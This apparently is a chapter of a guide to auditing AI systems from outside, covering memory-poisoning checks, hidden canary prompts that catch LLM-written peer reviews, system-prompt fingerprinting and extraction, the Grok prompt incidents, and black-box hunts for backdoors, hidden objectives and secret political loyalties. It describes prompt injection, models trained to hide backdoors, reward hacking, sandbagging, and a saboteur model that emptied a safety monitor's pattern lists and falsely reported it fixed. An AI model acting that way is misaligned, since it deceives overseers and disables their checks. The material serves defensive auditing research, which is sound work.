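A removal test has to treat each saved memory as another suspected passage. Many assistants let users view their memories and delete them one at a time, but an auditor should copy them first, because deleting an entry destroys the evidence. If the harness keeps dated copies, the auditor can rerun today's request with older ones to find when the behavior began. With a month of daily copies, this takes about five comparisons if the auditor halves the range each time. The auditor can then look for what the agent read that day. Microsoft suggests searching email, chat and click records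 for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "in future conversations". These records may not be kept for long, and Microsoft's own search tool covers up to 30 days of raw data.

### Planting a harmless instruction

An investigator can also hide their own instruction and check whether the agent follows it. Organizers of scientific conferences now do this to catch reviewers who give a paper to a chatbot and submit its answer as their own review. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) hid a line at the end of each paper telling a language model to begin its review with a made-up citation, such as "Following Baker et al. (2008)". When they hid the line as white text on a white page, an average of 98.6% of the models' reviews contained the citation. At least 94% of the citations remained after another model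 paraphrased the reviews.

Other ways of hiding the line were less reliable. Disguising it with a special font worked well on OpenAI's models but hardly ever on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Falsely accusing a reviewer is a serious matter, so the phrase has to be one that a person wouldn't write by accident. Rao and colleagues drew each paper's citation at random from 109,989 combinations of surname and year, so whatever an honest reviewer writes at the start of a review, the chance that it matches that paper's citation is at most 1 in 109,989.

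A large conference has tens of thousands of reviews, and testing each one adds another chance of a false accusation. The simple correction from the planning stage, dividing the threshold by the number of tests, doesn't work at this scale. Keeping the overall risk at 5% across 28,028 reviews would require a threshold of about 1 in 560,000 for each review, but the smallest p-value a match can produce is 1 in 109,989.

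Rao and colleagues instead count how often any citation from the list appears in any review, before looking at which citation belongs to which paper. If all of the reviews are by people, then

$$P(\text{at least one false accusation}) \le \frac{\text{appearances of listed citations}}{\text{citations on the list}}.$$

In 10,022 reviews from a 2021 conference, before ChatGPT existed, listed citations appeared about 320 times. The risk of at least one false accusation was therefore at most about $320 / 109{,}989 \approx 0.3\%$. If this bound is too high, the method drops the most common citations or sets some reviews aside until the bound is low enough. With the limit set at 0.1%, the method caught 92% of 100 machine-written reviews added by the researchers. It made no false accusations in that test or among 28,028 reviews from a 2024 conference.

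The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a version of this test in 2026. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers hid two phrases in each paper, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The organizers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The test flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people, and the conference rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of them. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false flag at 0.0001, and a person also checked every flagged review in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text.

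The true number of violations was probably higher. Most models followed the hidden line more than 80% of the time in trials, but not always, and the method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could have worked around it. A flag shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point, not that the model wrote the whole review.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later that year. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes two of the phrases, "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". An honest reviewer could easily write the second. One reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same prompt in all four of her assigned papers and in her own submission. If the organizers gave many papers the same phrases, the guarantee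 Rao and colleagues proved would not apply. The organizers wouldn't discuss the details, so they may have had other safeguards.

Planted text can also cast suspicion on the wrong people. Sören Auer, another NeurIPS reviewer, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden prompt in it to influence the review. He changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

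The same technique can show whether an agent obeys text in the material it reads. An auditor could hide a request in each of ten test pages asking the agent to include a random code word in its reply, use a different word for each page, and see which words appear. One run may be enough, because an agent is very unlikely to produce the right word by accident. The auditor still has to read the reply, since an agent that warns its user about the hidden request might also quote the word.

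An agent that outputs no code words could still be vulnerable, because it might ignore an odd request to use a particular word but follow an instruction that looks like a routine procedure. He et al. give an example of injected text that looks like company policy and asks for copies of all Slack messages as part of an "audit framework".

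## Testing for a hidden system prompt

An auditor with only a user's access usually can't read the operator's system prompt, or delete it and run the agent again as they could with a suspicious passage on a web page, so they have to work from the agent's answers. If the auditor has the text of a prompt, checking whether a deployment (a model as one company serves it, with its prompt, settings and tools) behaves as if it were using that text is fairly easy. Noticing that a deployment has changed since last month is also feasible, though the change may have nothing to do with the prompt. Working out an unknown instruction is much harder.

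### Confirming a known prompt

If a company publishes the system prompt of its shopping assistant, an auditor can test whether the assistant uses it by giving the prompt to a separate copy of the same model, asking both versions the same questions and comparing the answers. Even two answers from the same version will differ, so the auditor needs a two-sample test to check whether answers from different versions differ more than that.

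Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, developed a method for people who suspect that a competitor has copied their prompt. An auditor could use it as follows:

1. Choose 25 questions.
2. Ask each question three times with the known prompt. Convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the three.
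3. Do the same with an unrelated prompt from the same field. If the known prompt is for medical diagnosis, the unrelated one might be for drug interactions.
4. Ask the suspect deployment the same questions three times each, and average those embeddings too.
5. For each question $k$, calculate the gap

$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{suspect}}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{\text{unrelated}}),$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average embedding under the known prompt and $\cos$ measures how similar two embeddings are.

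6. Declare a match if the gap is positive for more than half of the questions.

The unrelated prompt serves as a baseline, because any two assistants will answer some questions similarly. High similarity is weak evidence unless it exceeds the similarity that the unrelated prompt produces.

Chen and colleagues found that, across 288,000 answers from four models, the choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variation in similarity between answers. The share was 42.9% for math word problems, where prompts can change how a model sets out its reasoning, but only 1.7% for a general-knowledge exam on which most questions have one standard answer. It therefore helps to pick questions that a model answers very differently under the known and unrelated prompts.

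Accuracy is measured by the AUC, which here is the chance that the gap on a question is larger for a true match than for a non-match. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUC for a single question was 0.876 when both deployments ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. The method combines 25 questions because a single question is not accurate enough.

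If each question correctly gives a positive gap with probability $p$, and the questions are independent, the chance that a vote over $T$ questions detects a true match is at least

$$1 - e^{-2T(p-1/2)^2}.$$

Chen and colleagues found $p = 0.786$ across all their experiments. For 25 questions, this gives

$$1 - e^{-2 \times 25 \times 0.286^2} = 1 - e^{-4.09} \approx 0.983.$$

The exact binomial probability is even higher, over 0.999. But the questions aren't independent, because whatever makes one uninformative about a deployment often affects the others. Suppose that $p$ is 0.82 for nine deployments in ten and 0.48 for the tenth. The average is still 0.786, but the vote now detects only about 94% of matches. Asking more questions won't help with the tenth deployment, since most of its gaps point the wrong way. The experiments had similar failures. In 10 of the 128 combinations of models and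 question sets, the copied prompt's answers were no closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's were. A data-loading error accounts for some of these failures.

The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms. Chen and colleagues expect the gap to average about zero for a deployment with an unrelated prompt. If positive and negative gaps are equally likely, a majority vote will produce a false match half the time. Requiring 18 positive gaps out of 25 lowers the false-positive rate to about 2%, but also lowers the detection rate to about 85%. With 50 questions and a threshold of 32, the false-positive rate would be about 3% and the detection rate about 99%. These figures all assume independent questions, so an auditor should measure the false-positive rate on several deployments known to use other prompts.

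Rewording the prompt hardly affected detection, but changing the style of the answers sometimes weakened it. Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone cut the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short, structured answers, but made almost no difference on the general-knowledge exam. Chen and colleagues advise against using the method on anyone who is likely to know about it.

### When a close match is not enough

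The shopping company might publish its real prompt but leave out one sentence, such as an instruction to favor a certain brand. The assistant's answers would still be much closer to those produced with the published prompt than to those produced with an unrelated one, so the method above would show a match. To detect the omission, the auditor has to test whether the assistant's answers differ at all from those produced with the published prompt.

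A *permutation test* does this. Say the auditor has ten answers to a question from the assistant and ten from a copy running the published prompt. The auditor calculates the distance $S$ between the two groups' average embeddings, then shuffles all 20 answers, splits them into two new groups of ten and calculates the distance again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one:

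$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with a distance of } S \text{ or more}}{B}$$

If the two prompts produce the same distribution of answers, randomly reassigning the answers between the prompts should give distances between the two groups similar to the real one. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.004.

This works only if the auditor asks about something the missing sentence affects. A thousand questions about refunds won't expose an instruction to favor a brand of laptop. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of AI models, similarly notes that a reseller may pass without serving the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

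### Noticing that a deployment has changed

An auditor without the prompt's text can compare a deployment with its own past behavior. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem, along with the question of whether a provider really serves the model it advertises. They had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, about ten times each, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They then calculated

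$$\text{MMD} = \text{agreement within A} + \text{agreement within B} - 2 \times \text{agreement between A and B}.$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two answers from deployment A match at 12 positions on average, two from deployment B also match at 12, and an answer from A and an answer from B match at 9. The score is then $12 + 12 - 2 \times 9 = 6$. It should be about zero if the deployments are identical.

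In simulations, this test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressed weights or a hidden watermark. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. They also found that fine-tuning a model on code measurably changed how it continued Wikipedia articles. A narrow system prompt may not have such broad effects, so a test that detects retraining could miss a new instruction.

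Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running this test every hour on one model would cost about $146 a year, compared with $0.14 for their own method. They send the letter "x" and record the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody changes anything, so they compare averages with a permutation test. In laboratory trials on slightly altered models, their method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the older test. The alterations included fine-tuning and deleting weights, but not new system prompts, so the method's detection rate for new system prompts is unknown.

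Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of these affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details and two others didn't reply, so it isn't known how many of the 37 were false alarms.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. The method first searches for "border inputs", for which even a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, and then monitors the model's replies to those inputs. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only the replies.

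### Why a change may not be a new prompt

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested how much a deployment's settings affect such comparisons. Their method asks a model 50 times to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colors, and does this for five different lists. Models have favorites, and the favorites differ between models. For each list, a chi-squared test compares the suspect's choices with those of a trusted copy. The five p-values are then combined using

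$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi}.$$

This gives small p-values much more weight than large ones. If one list gives 0.001 and the others give 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the combined p-value is about 0.005. A plain average would be 0.44, so the four uninformative lists would hide the strong evidence from the first.

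The 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. For those models, the test distinguished the real model from substitutes more than 99.5% of the time.

The next tests kept the model the same but changed its system prompt or settings. Moderate changes, such as asking for lowercase answers, made DeepSeek Flash fail the test at least 99% of the time. Larger changes, such as adding a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also failed every time under most of the larger changes, but always passed under some. A hidden prompt can therefore alter a model's answers to unrelated questions. However, a harmless style instruction can do the same, and the test can miss a substantial change.

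Miao and colleagues stress that their test can't determine the cause of a difference. An auditor needs follow-up checks for that:

| Possible cause | A check that can help |
|---|---|
| A different or retrained model | Compare the answers with saved answers from other known models |
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money) | Run an open-weight model at several levels of precision and compare each |
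| Temperature or other sampling settings | Compare the model's underlying token probabilities, which temperature doesn't affect |
| Retrieval or tools | Turn off web search, or ask questions that need no lookup |
| New hardware or serving software | Compare with another provider of the same model |
| A new system prompt | Compare the product with the same model on the developer's API, where the auditor chooses the prompt |

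The last comparison is especially useful if the auditor has earlier answers from both services. If the product's answers have changed but the API model's haven't, and both services run the same version of the model, new weights are unlikely to be the cause.

The method from Chen and colleagues covers only single questions and answers, and the choice-list test also uses isolated requests. An auditor could adapt the choice-list test to an agent by giving it the same small task 50 times and counting how often it calls each tool first. A hidden instruction to copy every file to a monitoring service might not change what the agent writes, but it would change those counts.

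### Grok in May 2025

Grok's digressions about South Africa were obvious without a statistical test. On May 14, a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Grok gave the figures and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Other users got similar digressions after asking about HBO's name changes or a message from the pope.

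Before xAI explained what had happened, two computer scientists told 404 Media that they suspected the system prompt. One of them, Matthew Guzdial, argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only answers to relevant questions and would have taken longer to make. The other, Mark Riedl, also considered a botched round of fine-tuning, or a change like the one behind "Golden Gate Claude". For that 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified a pattern inside its model until the model brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in answers to unrelated questions. So irrelevant answers alone couldn't rule out a change inside the model.

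The digressions stopped within hours, which was better evidence of a system prompt because an operator can edit a prompt faster than it can retrain a model. But an operator can also quickly switch back to older weights, so this wasn't conclusive either.

The main evidence was xAI's statement blaming an unauthorized edit to the prompt. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company said the edit happened at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement is consistent with the off-topic answers and their sudden end, and most observers accepted it. However, it didn't include the text of the edit, and a company may prefer blaming one person's unauthorized change to blaming its model.

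Outsiders could have checked the stated time against Grok's public replies. If the digressions began before 3:15 a.m., the edit can't be the whole explanation. Platformer describes them as lasting several hours on Wednesday, but *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reported that users had noticed them over "the last few days". Someone had already deleted many of the replies, which made the timing harder to check. An auditor who sees strange behavior in a public product should immediately save examples with their timestamps.

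The evidence was much better in an earlier incident, because users had the instruction's wording and the company confirmed both the edit and its effect. In February 2025, users read Grok's system prompt, which xAI let anyone see at the time, and found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had added it without asking for approval.

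xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, but a published file may not contain everything that reaches the model. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as tracing the problem to an update in "an upstream code path". To rule out this sort of error, an auditor would need to see the full text that the software sends to the model, not only the file that the company publishes.

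### Why a model might invent its own prompt

During the May incident, several people asked Grok what its instructions were. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* describes how Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, obtained what Grok presented as its "verbatim" system prompt. The text included an order to accept the narrative of "white genocide" as real. Nolan and Smith got a similar explanation.

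A language model produces likely text whether or not the text is true. When asked for its instructions, it may copy the real prompt from its context or write something that sounds like a system prompt and explains the behavior the user has just complained about. *Grok Goes Bonkers Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2025) quotes Tufekci herself as saying that it was "just as possible" that Grok had made the story up.

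There were reasons to doubt Grok's account. Futurism noticed that Grok cited users' posts and news reports as evidence that someone had tampered with it. People on X were already speculating about the cause by then, so Grok's account may have repeated their theories. The alleged order also doesn't fit the replies very well. Grok's answer about HBO included the phrase "skeptical of both narratives", although the order was supposedly to accept one of them as real. One possible explanation, from Riedl, is that models can behave unpredictably when a hidden instruction conflicts with their other instructions.

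Some operators deliberately make extraction unreliable. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) describes a defense that checks each reply for signs of the secret prompt. If it finds any, it discards the reply and has the model answer again with a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions. An auditor who asks for the system prompt may receive the dummy, which looks real and contains nothing suspicious.

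Jiang and colleagues chose this design because refusing to answer would also leak information. If an assistant blocks any reply that contains part of its prompt, an auditor can write a guess, such as "Recommend Relecloud whenever possible", and ask the assistant to repeat it. A refusal suggests that the guess is close. The auditor should also try harmless sentences of the same kind, because the assistant may refuse to repeat those too.

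### Running the extracted text on a clean copy

A better way to check an extracted prompt is to see whether it produces the behavior. For Grok, the procedure would have gone like this:

1. Ask for the prompt several times in new conversations with web search turned off. If the wording changes a lot each time, the model is probably making it up. If it stays the same, it could be the real prompt or a dummy.
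2. Get access to the same model without the operator's prompt, usually through the developer's API.
3. Give this clean copy the extracted text as its system prompt, and ask it ordinary questions about baseball, television and so on.
4. Ask the same questions with no system prompt, and again with a prompt of the same length on another controversial subject.
5. Count how many answers bring up South Africa in each condition, and compare them with saved answers from the real deployment.

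Suppose South Africa comes up in 34 of 50 answers from the deployment, 31 of 50 with the extracted text, and none in the other two conditions. The extracted text is clearly enough to cause the behavior, and does so about as often as the real prompt. But a differently worded instruction to discuss South Africa might do the same, so the auditor should also test a few alternatives. If they all work equally well, the experiment is evidence for the gist of the extracted prompt but not its exact wording.

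If the extracted text has no effect, the model may have invented it, or the extraction may have missed an important part. The clean copy might also be a different version from the one in the product.

The fingerprinting method from Chen and colleagues can tolerate errors in the extracted text. When they had a language model simulate noisy extractions of a prompt, the AUC on the general-knowledge exam was 0.982, compared with 0.886 for a careful paraphrase. An auditor with only a rough copy can therefore still use the method, but a match is weak evidence that any individual sentence in the copy is accurate, including the one the auditor cares about most.

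With an open-weight model, the auditor can compare candidate prompts more precisely by calculating how likely each one makes the replies that the deployment actually gave. Jiang and colleagues use this kind of score to detect leaks. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} \log P(r_l \mid \text{prompt}, \text{question}, r_1, \dots, r_{l-1}),$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the tokens of the reply. Small differences in this average add up over a long reply. If one candidate scores $-0.9$ and another scores $-1.0$ on a reply of 200 tokens, the first makes that reply $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely. The calculation assumes that the auditor has the same model and sampling settings as the deployment, and it can only rank the prompts that the auditor thought to try. It is also usually impossible with closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, because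 their APIs don't report the probability of arbitrary text.

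## Questioning the model and staging scenarios

A backdoor in a model's weights is present in every copy of the model, but it has no text for an auditor to extract. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs might still get the model to describe the backdoor, or might stage a situation that triggers it. The model can describe the backdoor only if it has learned something about its own behavior that it can put into words. Staging requires a person or another AI to happen to find the trigger.

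### Asking directly

Asking a model about its own behavior can be informative. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behavior. The models could still describe it. For example, one that had learned to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Models could sometimes also report having a backdoor when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't name the trigger.

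*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses a stricter standard for "backdoor self-awareness", requiring the model to name the trigger. An answer that names the trigger is also more useful, because an auditor can test the supposed trigger in a prompt.

Whether a model confesses depends heavily on how it learned the behavior. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned the behavior from made-up documents that described it, and half from sample conversations that demonstrated it. At first, the models trained on documents confessed often, while most of those trained on conversations didn't confess reliably. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, which lowered the rates, especially when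 the training penalized confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers.

Someone planting a backdoor would normally train the model on examples of the trigger and payload, and would have no reason to add documents explaining them. Real backdoored models may therefore resemble the ones that seldom reveal their backdoors when questioned.

Models also make false confessions. Lamerton and Roger had a language model pick out admissions of secret loyalty from their audits. It flagged 106 answers, but the researchers confirmed only 71 when they checked by hand. They warn that models questioned this way often invent plausible loyalties.

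Training a model to report on itself doesn't remove the problem. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to do this if the auditor has the model's weights. Researchers fine-tune many copies of a model to have known behaviors, then train a single add-on that makes each copy describe its own. The auditor attaches the add-on to a suspect model and asks what it has learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested this on some models where the add-on almost never gave a true report. More than 95% of the time, the add-on described a wrong behavior instead of reporting nothing. A newer add-on, trained on the suspect model's own training data, invented behaviors about half as often, but an auditor with that data could also read it directly.

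An auditor should treat a confession as a prediction to test. If a shopping assistant reports that it favors Relecloud, the auditor can ask it to compare cloud providers with the names swapped. The auditor should also ask a matched control the same questions, because a confession is not evidence of hidden instructions if the control makes it just as often.

### Starting the answer for the model

A model that has learned to deny having instructions may begin every answer with a denial. An auditor can skip the denial by writing the first few words of the reply and having the model continue, which researchers call *prefilling*. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used openings such as "My loyalty is to" and "As I plan my response I should remember not to mention".

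A prefilled opening like "My loyalty is to" calls for a name, so even a model with no loyalties will give one. The name is evidence of a hidden loyalty only if the suspect model gives it much more often than a control model does. Even with controls, neither prefills nor direct questions reliably revealed the conditional backdoors in *Phantom Transfer*. The researchers couldn't try prefills on the closed models they tested, such as GPT-4.1, because those models don't let users write the start of a reply.

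Asking the model afterwards whether it meant what it wrote doesn't help much. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that when a prefill had forced a reply, ten open models still said they had intended it 25.3% of the time on average. Models also rarely object without being asked. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers planted text in a conversation's history and let 14 models continue from it. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations, even if it could spot the tampering when asked. A smooth continuation therefore doesn't show that the planted text matches anything the model had learned.

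### Letting the model write both sides

Training a model not to confess mostly covers what it writes as the assistant. But a language model can also write the user's messages, and these may resemble the conversations it trained on. One hidden behavior in *AuditBench* was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models rarely discovered this. When the investigator had the models write many user messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. It followed this up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

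An auditor can also drop the chat format and have the model continue plain text. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained a version of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. Given the words "The next time I'm deployed," the model continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The person who audited it had not found this.

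In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) gave a model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then fed each output back as the next input for up to ten steps. This loop is meant to move the text toward the model's fine-tuning data until it contains a trigger. They tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loops exposed a backdoor in 23 of the 120 combinations (19.2%), while repeating the same prompt exposed one in only a single combination.

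If every prompt had a 19.2% chance of success on every model, 20 prompts would almost always be enough:

$$1 - (1 - 0.192)^{20} \approx 98.6\%.$$

However, one of the six models never produced a payload in any of its 20 loops, so the chance clearly varies between models. The test was also easier than a real audit, because the training data covered eleven kinds of attack, which gave the loops many triggers to run into, and the payloads were openly malicious strings. Two of the 25 detections were false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both and still caught the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain would need new models to confirm that cutoff. All six models had backdoors, so these figures don't show how often the method would flag a clean model.

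### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model on documents describing about fifty supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that recommend films. The researchers then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

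Four teams investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

One team's failure is weak evidence that query access may not be enough, since a method that works half the time could also fail once. The team had neither the weights nor the data, so we can't tell from this game which it needed more.

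Querying the model did reveal some information. The model mentioned the flaws in reward models in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% when it continued a plain-text passage about an assistant behaving strangely. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, an auditor would need about 250 samples at the lower rate or 25 at the higher one, and would then have to recognize the mention's importance.

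*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. The new model readily explained its habits before it was trained against confession, but almost never did afterwards, even when the AI questioning it had been told the secret and could write the start of its replies. The two sampling methods also stopped working, though each was tried only 100 times. At the original rate of 1.2%, the user-message method would produce no hits in 100 samples about 30% of the time, so its result may not differ from the original. The plain-text method should have produced about eleven hits at its original rate of 11.4%, so it did do worse on the rebuilt model.

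### Automated auditors

AI investigators can play the same game repeatedly, whereas human teams know the answer after the first time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic investigator that found the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game in 13% of attempts. When researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. But these investigators could also search the training data and use interpretability tools, and both were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used the same game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

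The *AuditBench* experiments compared how well an AI investigator performed with different tools. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus prefills, user messages or plain text that it had to set up itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
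| Chat, plus summaries of staged conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote up to 100 prefills at a time | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper that had the model write up to 100 user messages at a time | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote up to 100 plain-text openings at a time | 58.0% |

The sampling methods were useful only when run many times. Without guidance, the investigator often didn't use them, or used prefills that the model would probably have written anyway.

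Most of the improvement came from models that had learned their behavior from documents. The hardest models had learned theirs from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On those, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model had a planted behavior, so it is unknown how often the investigator would have accused a model without one. An investigator that always guessed flattery and self-promotion would be right about some of these models without learning anything about them.

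The staged conversations in the table came from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. Petri gives an AI auditor short descriptions of situations. The auditor turns each one into a conversation with the model, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools, and another AI scores what the model did. This can catch a payload that the model would never admit to, if one of the situations contains the trigger. Petri's summaries helped the investigator identify models that gave in to users who were wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But the summaries distracted it from other behaviors, and it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, down from 60.

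Treutlein and colleagues tested a person and Petri together. They prepared three saboteurs and two benign models, and Petri produced about 2,100 conversations with each from about 700 starting situations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. In one incriminating conversation, a saboteur had to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns, then reported that the service was fixed.

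Petri's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. If 10 of 2,100 conversations had a sabotage score of 10 instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.04, which is easy to miss because benign models sometimes misbehave too. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations, and an auditor using such a tool should do the same.

None of these saboteurs had learned to hide what it was doing. *Auditing games for sandbagging* describes a game in which two of the five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The investigators used queries and probes for signs of deception inside the models, but classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three that coin flips would get right on average.

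### Models loyal to one politician

A secret loyalty with a narrow trigger is especially hard to find by questioning. Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage already extreme users to act for one politician. The training data included conversations in which the model refused because the user was not extreme or the politician was someone else. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without these refusals also encouraged extreme acts for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, compared with none when the refusals were included.

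In new conversations that met the conditions, the three models showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. The researchers then audited them with direct questions, prefilled replies, prefilled private notes, plain-text continuation and model-written user messages. They used ten prompts per method, three times each, repeated this at five levels of auditor knowledge, and checked every apparent detection by hand.

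| What the auditor knew | Best result for any method and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 30 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 30 |
| The above, and what kind of user activates the loyalty | 0 of 30 |
| The politician, but not what activates the loyalty | 5 of 30 (17%), direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model |
| Both | 10 of 30 (33%), direct questions to the 32-billion-parameter model |

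Zero out of 30 doesn't mean that a method never works. With no successes in $n$ tries, the upper end of the usual 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{3.84}{30 + 3.84} \approx 11\%.$$

The one-sided formula used earlier for clean test runs gives a slightly lower limit, 9.5%. A method that works one time in ten could therefore have produced this result, and an auditor who made a few hundred tries with it would probably find the loyalty. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 380 tries without a success. All five methods together made 150 tries per model at each level, which lowers the limit for their average to 2.5%, but repeating a prompt provides less information than trying a new one.

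The scoring was also strict, counting an admission only if the model named the politician, the kind of user and the encouragement of extreme acts. This excluded invented loyalties, but also partial admissions that a real auditor might have followed up.

Knowing who the politician was helped a little. The 5 of 30 result is the best of many at that level, and comparing it with 0 of 30 for the unmodified model gives $p \approx 0.05$, so it is weak evidence by itself. Across all methods, though, there were 21 verified detections in 450 tries on the three loyal models and none on their unmodified versions, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the loyal examples into a much larger amount of harmless data, the loyalty still appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of suitable conversations, but no method detected it in more than 1 of 30 tries at this level.

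### Why unmodified models looked loyal

Petri did no better until the auditor was told both the politician and the kind of user. The auditor then played angry, desperate supporters who wanted to do something drastic. Each of the three loyal models encouraged them in 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations, but the smallest unmodified model did so in 70%.

That model had no loyalty to anyone. A model with weak safety training may go along with almost anything when a user pushes hard. If every staged user supports the same politician, the model's answers will all seem to favor that politician, even though the pattern comes from the prompts rather than the model's weights.

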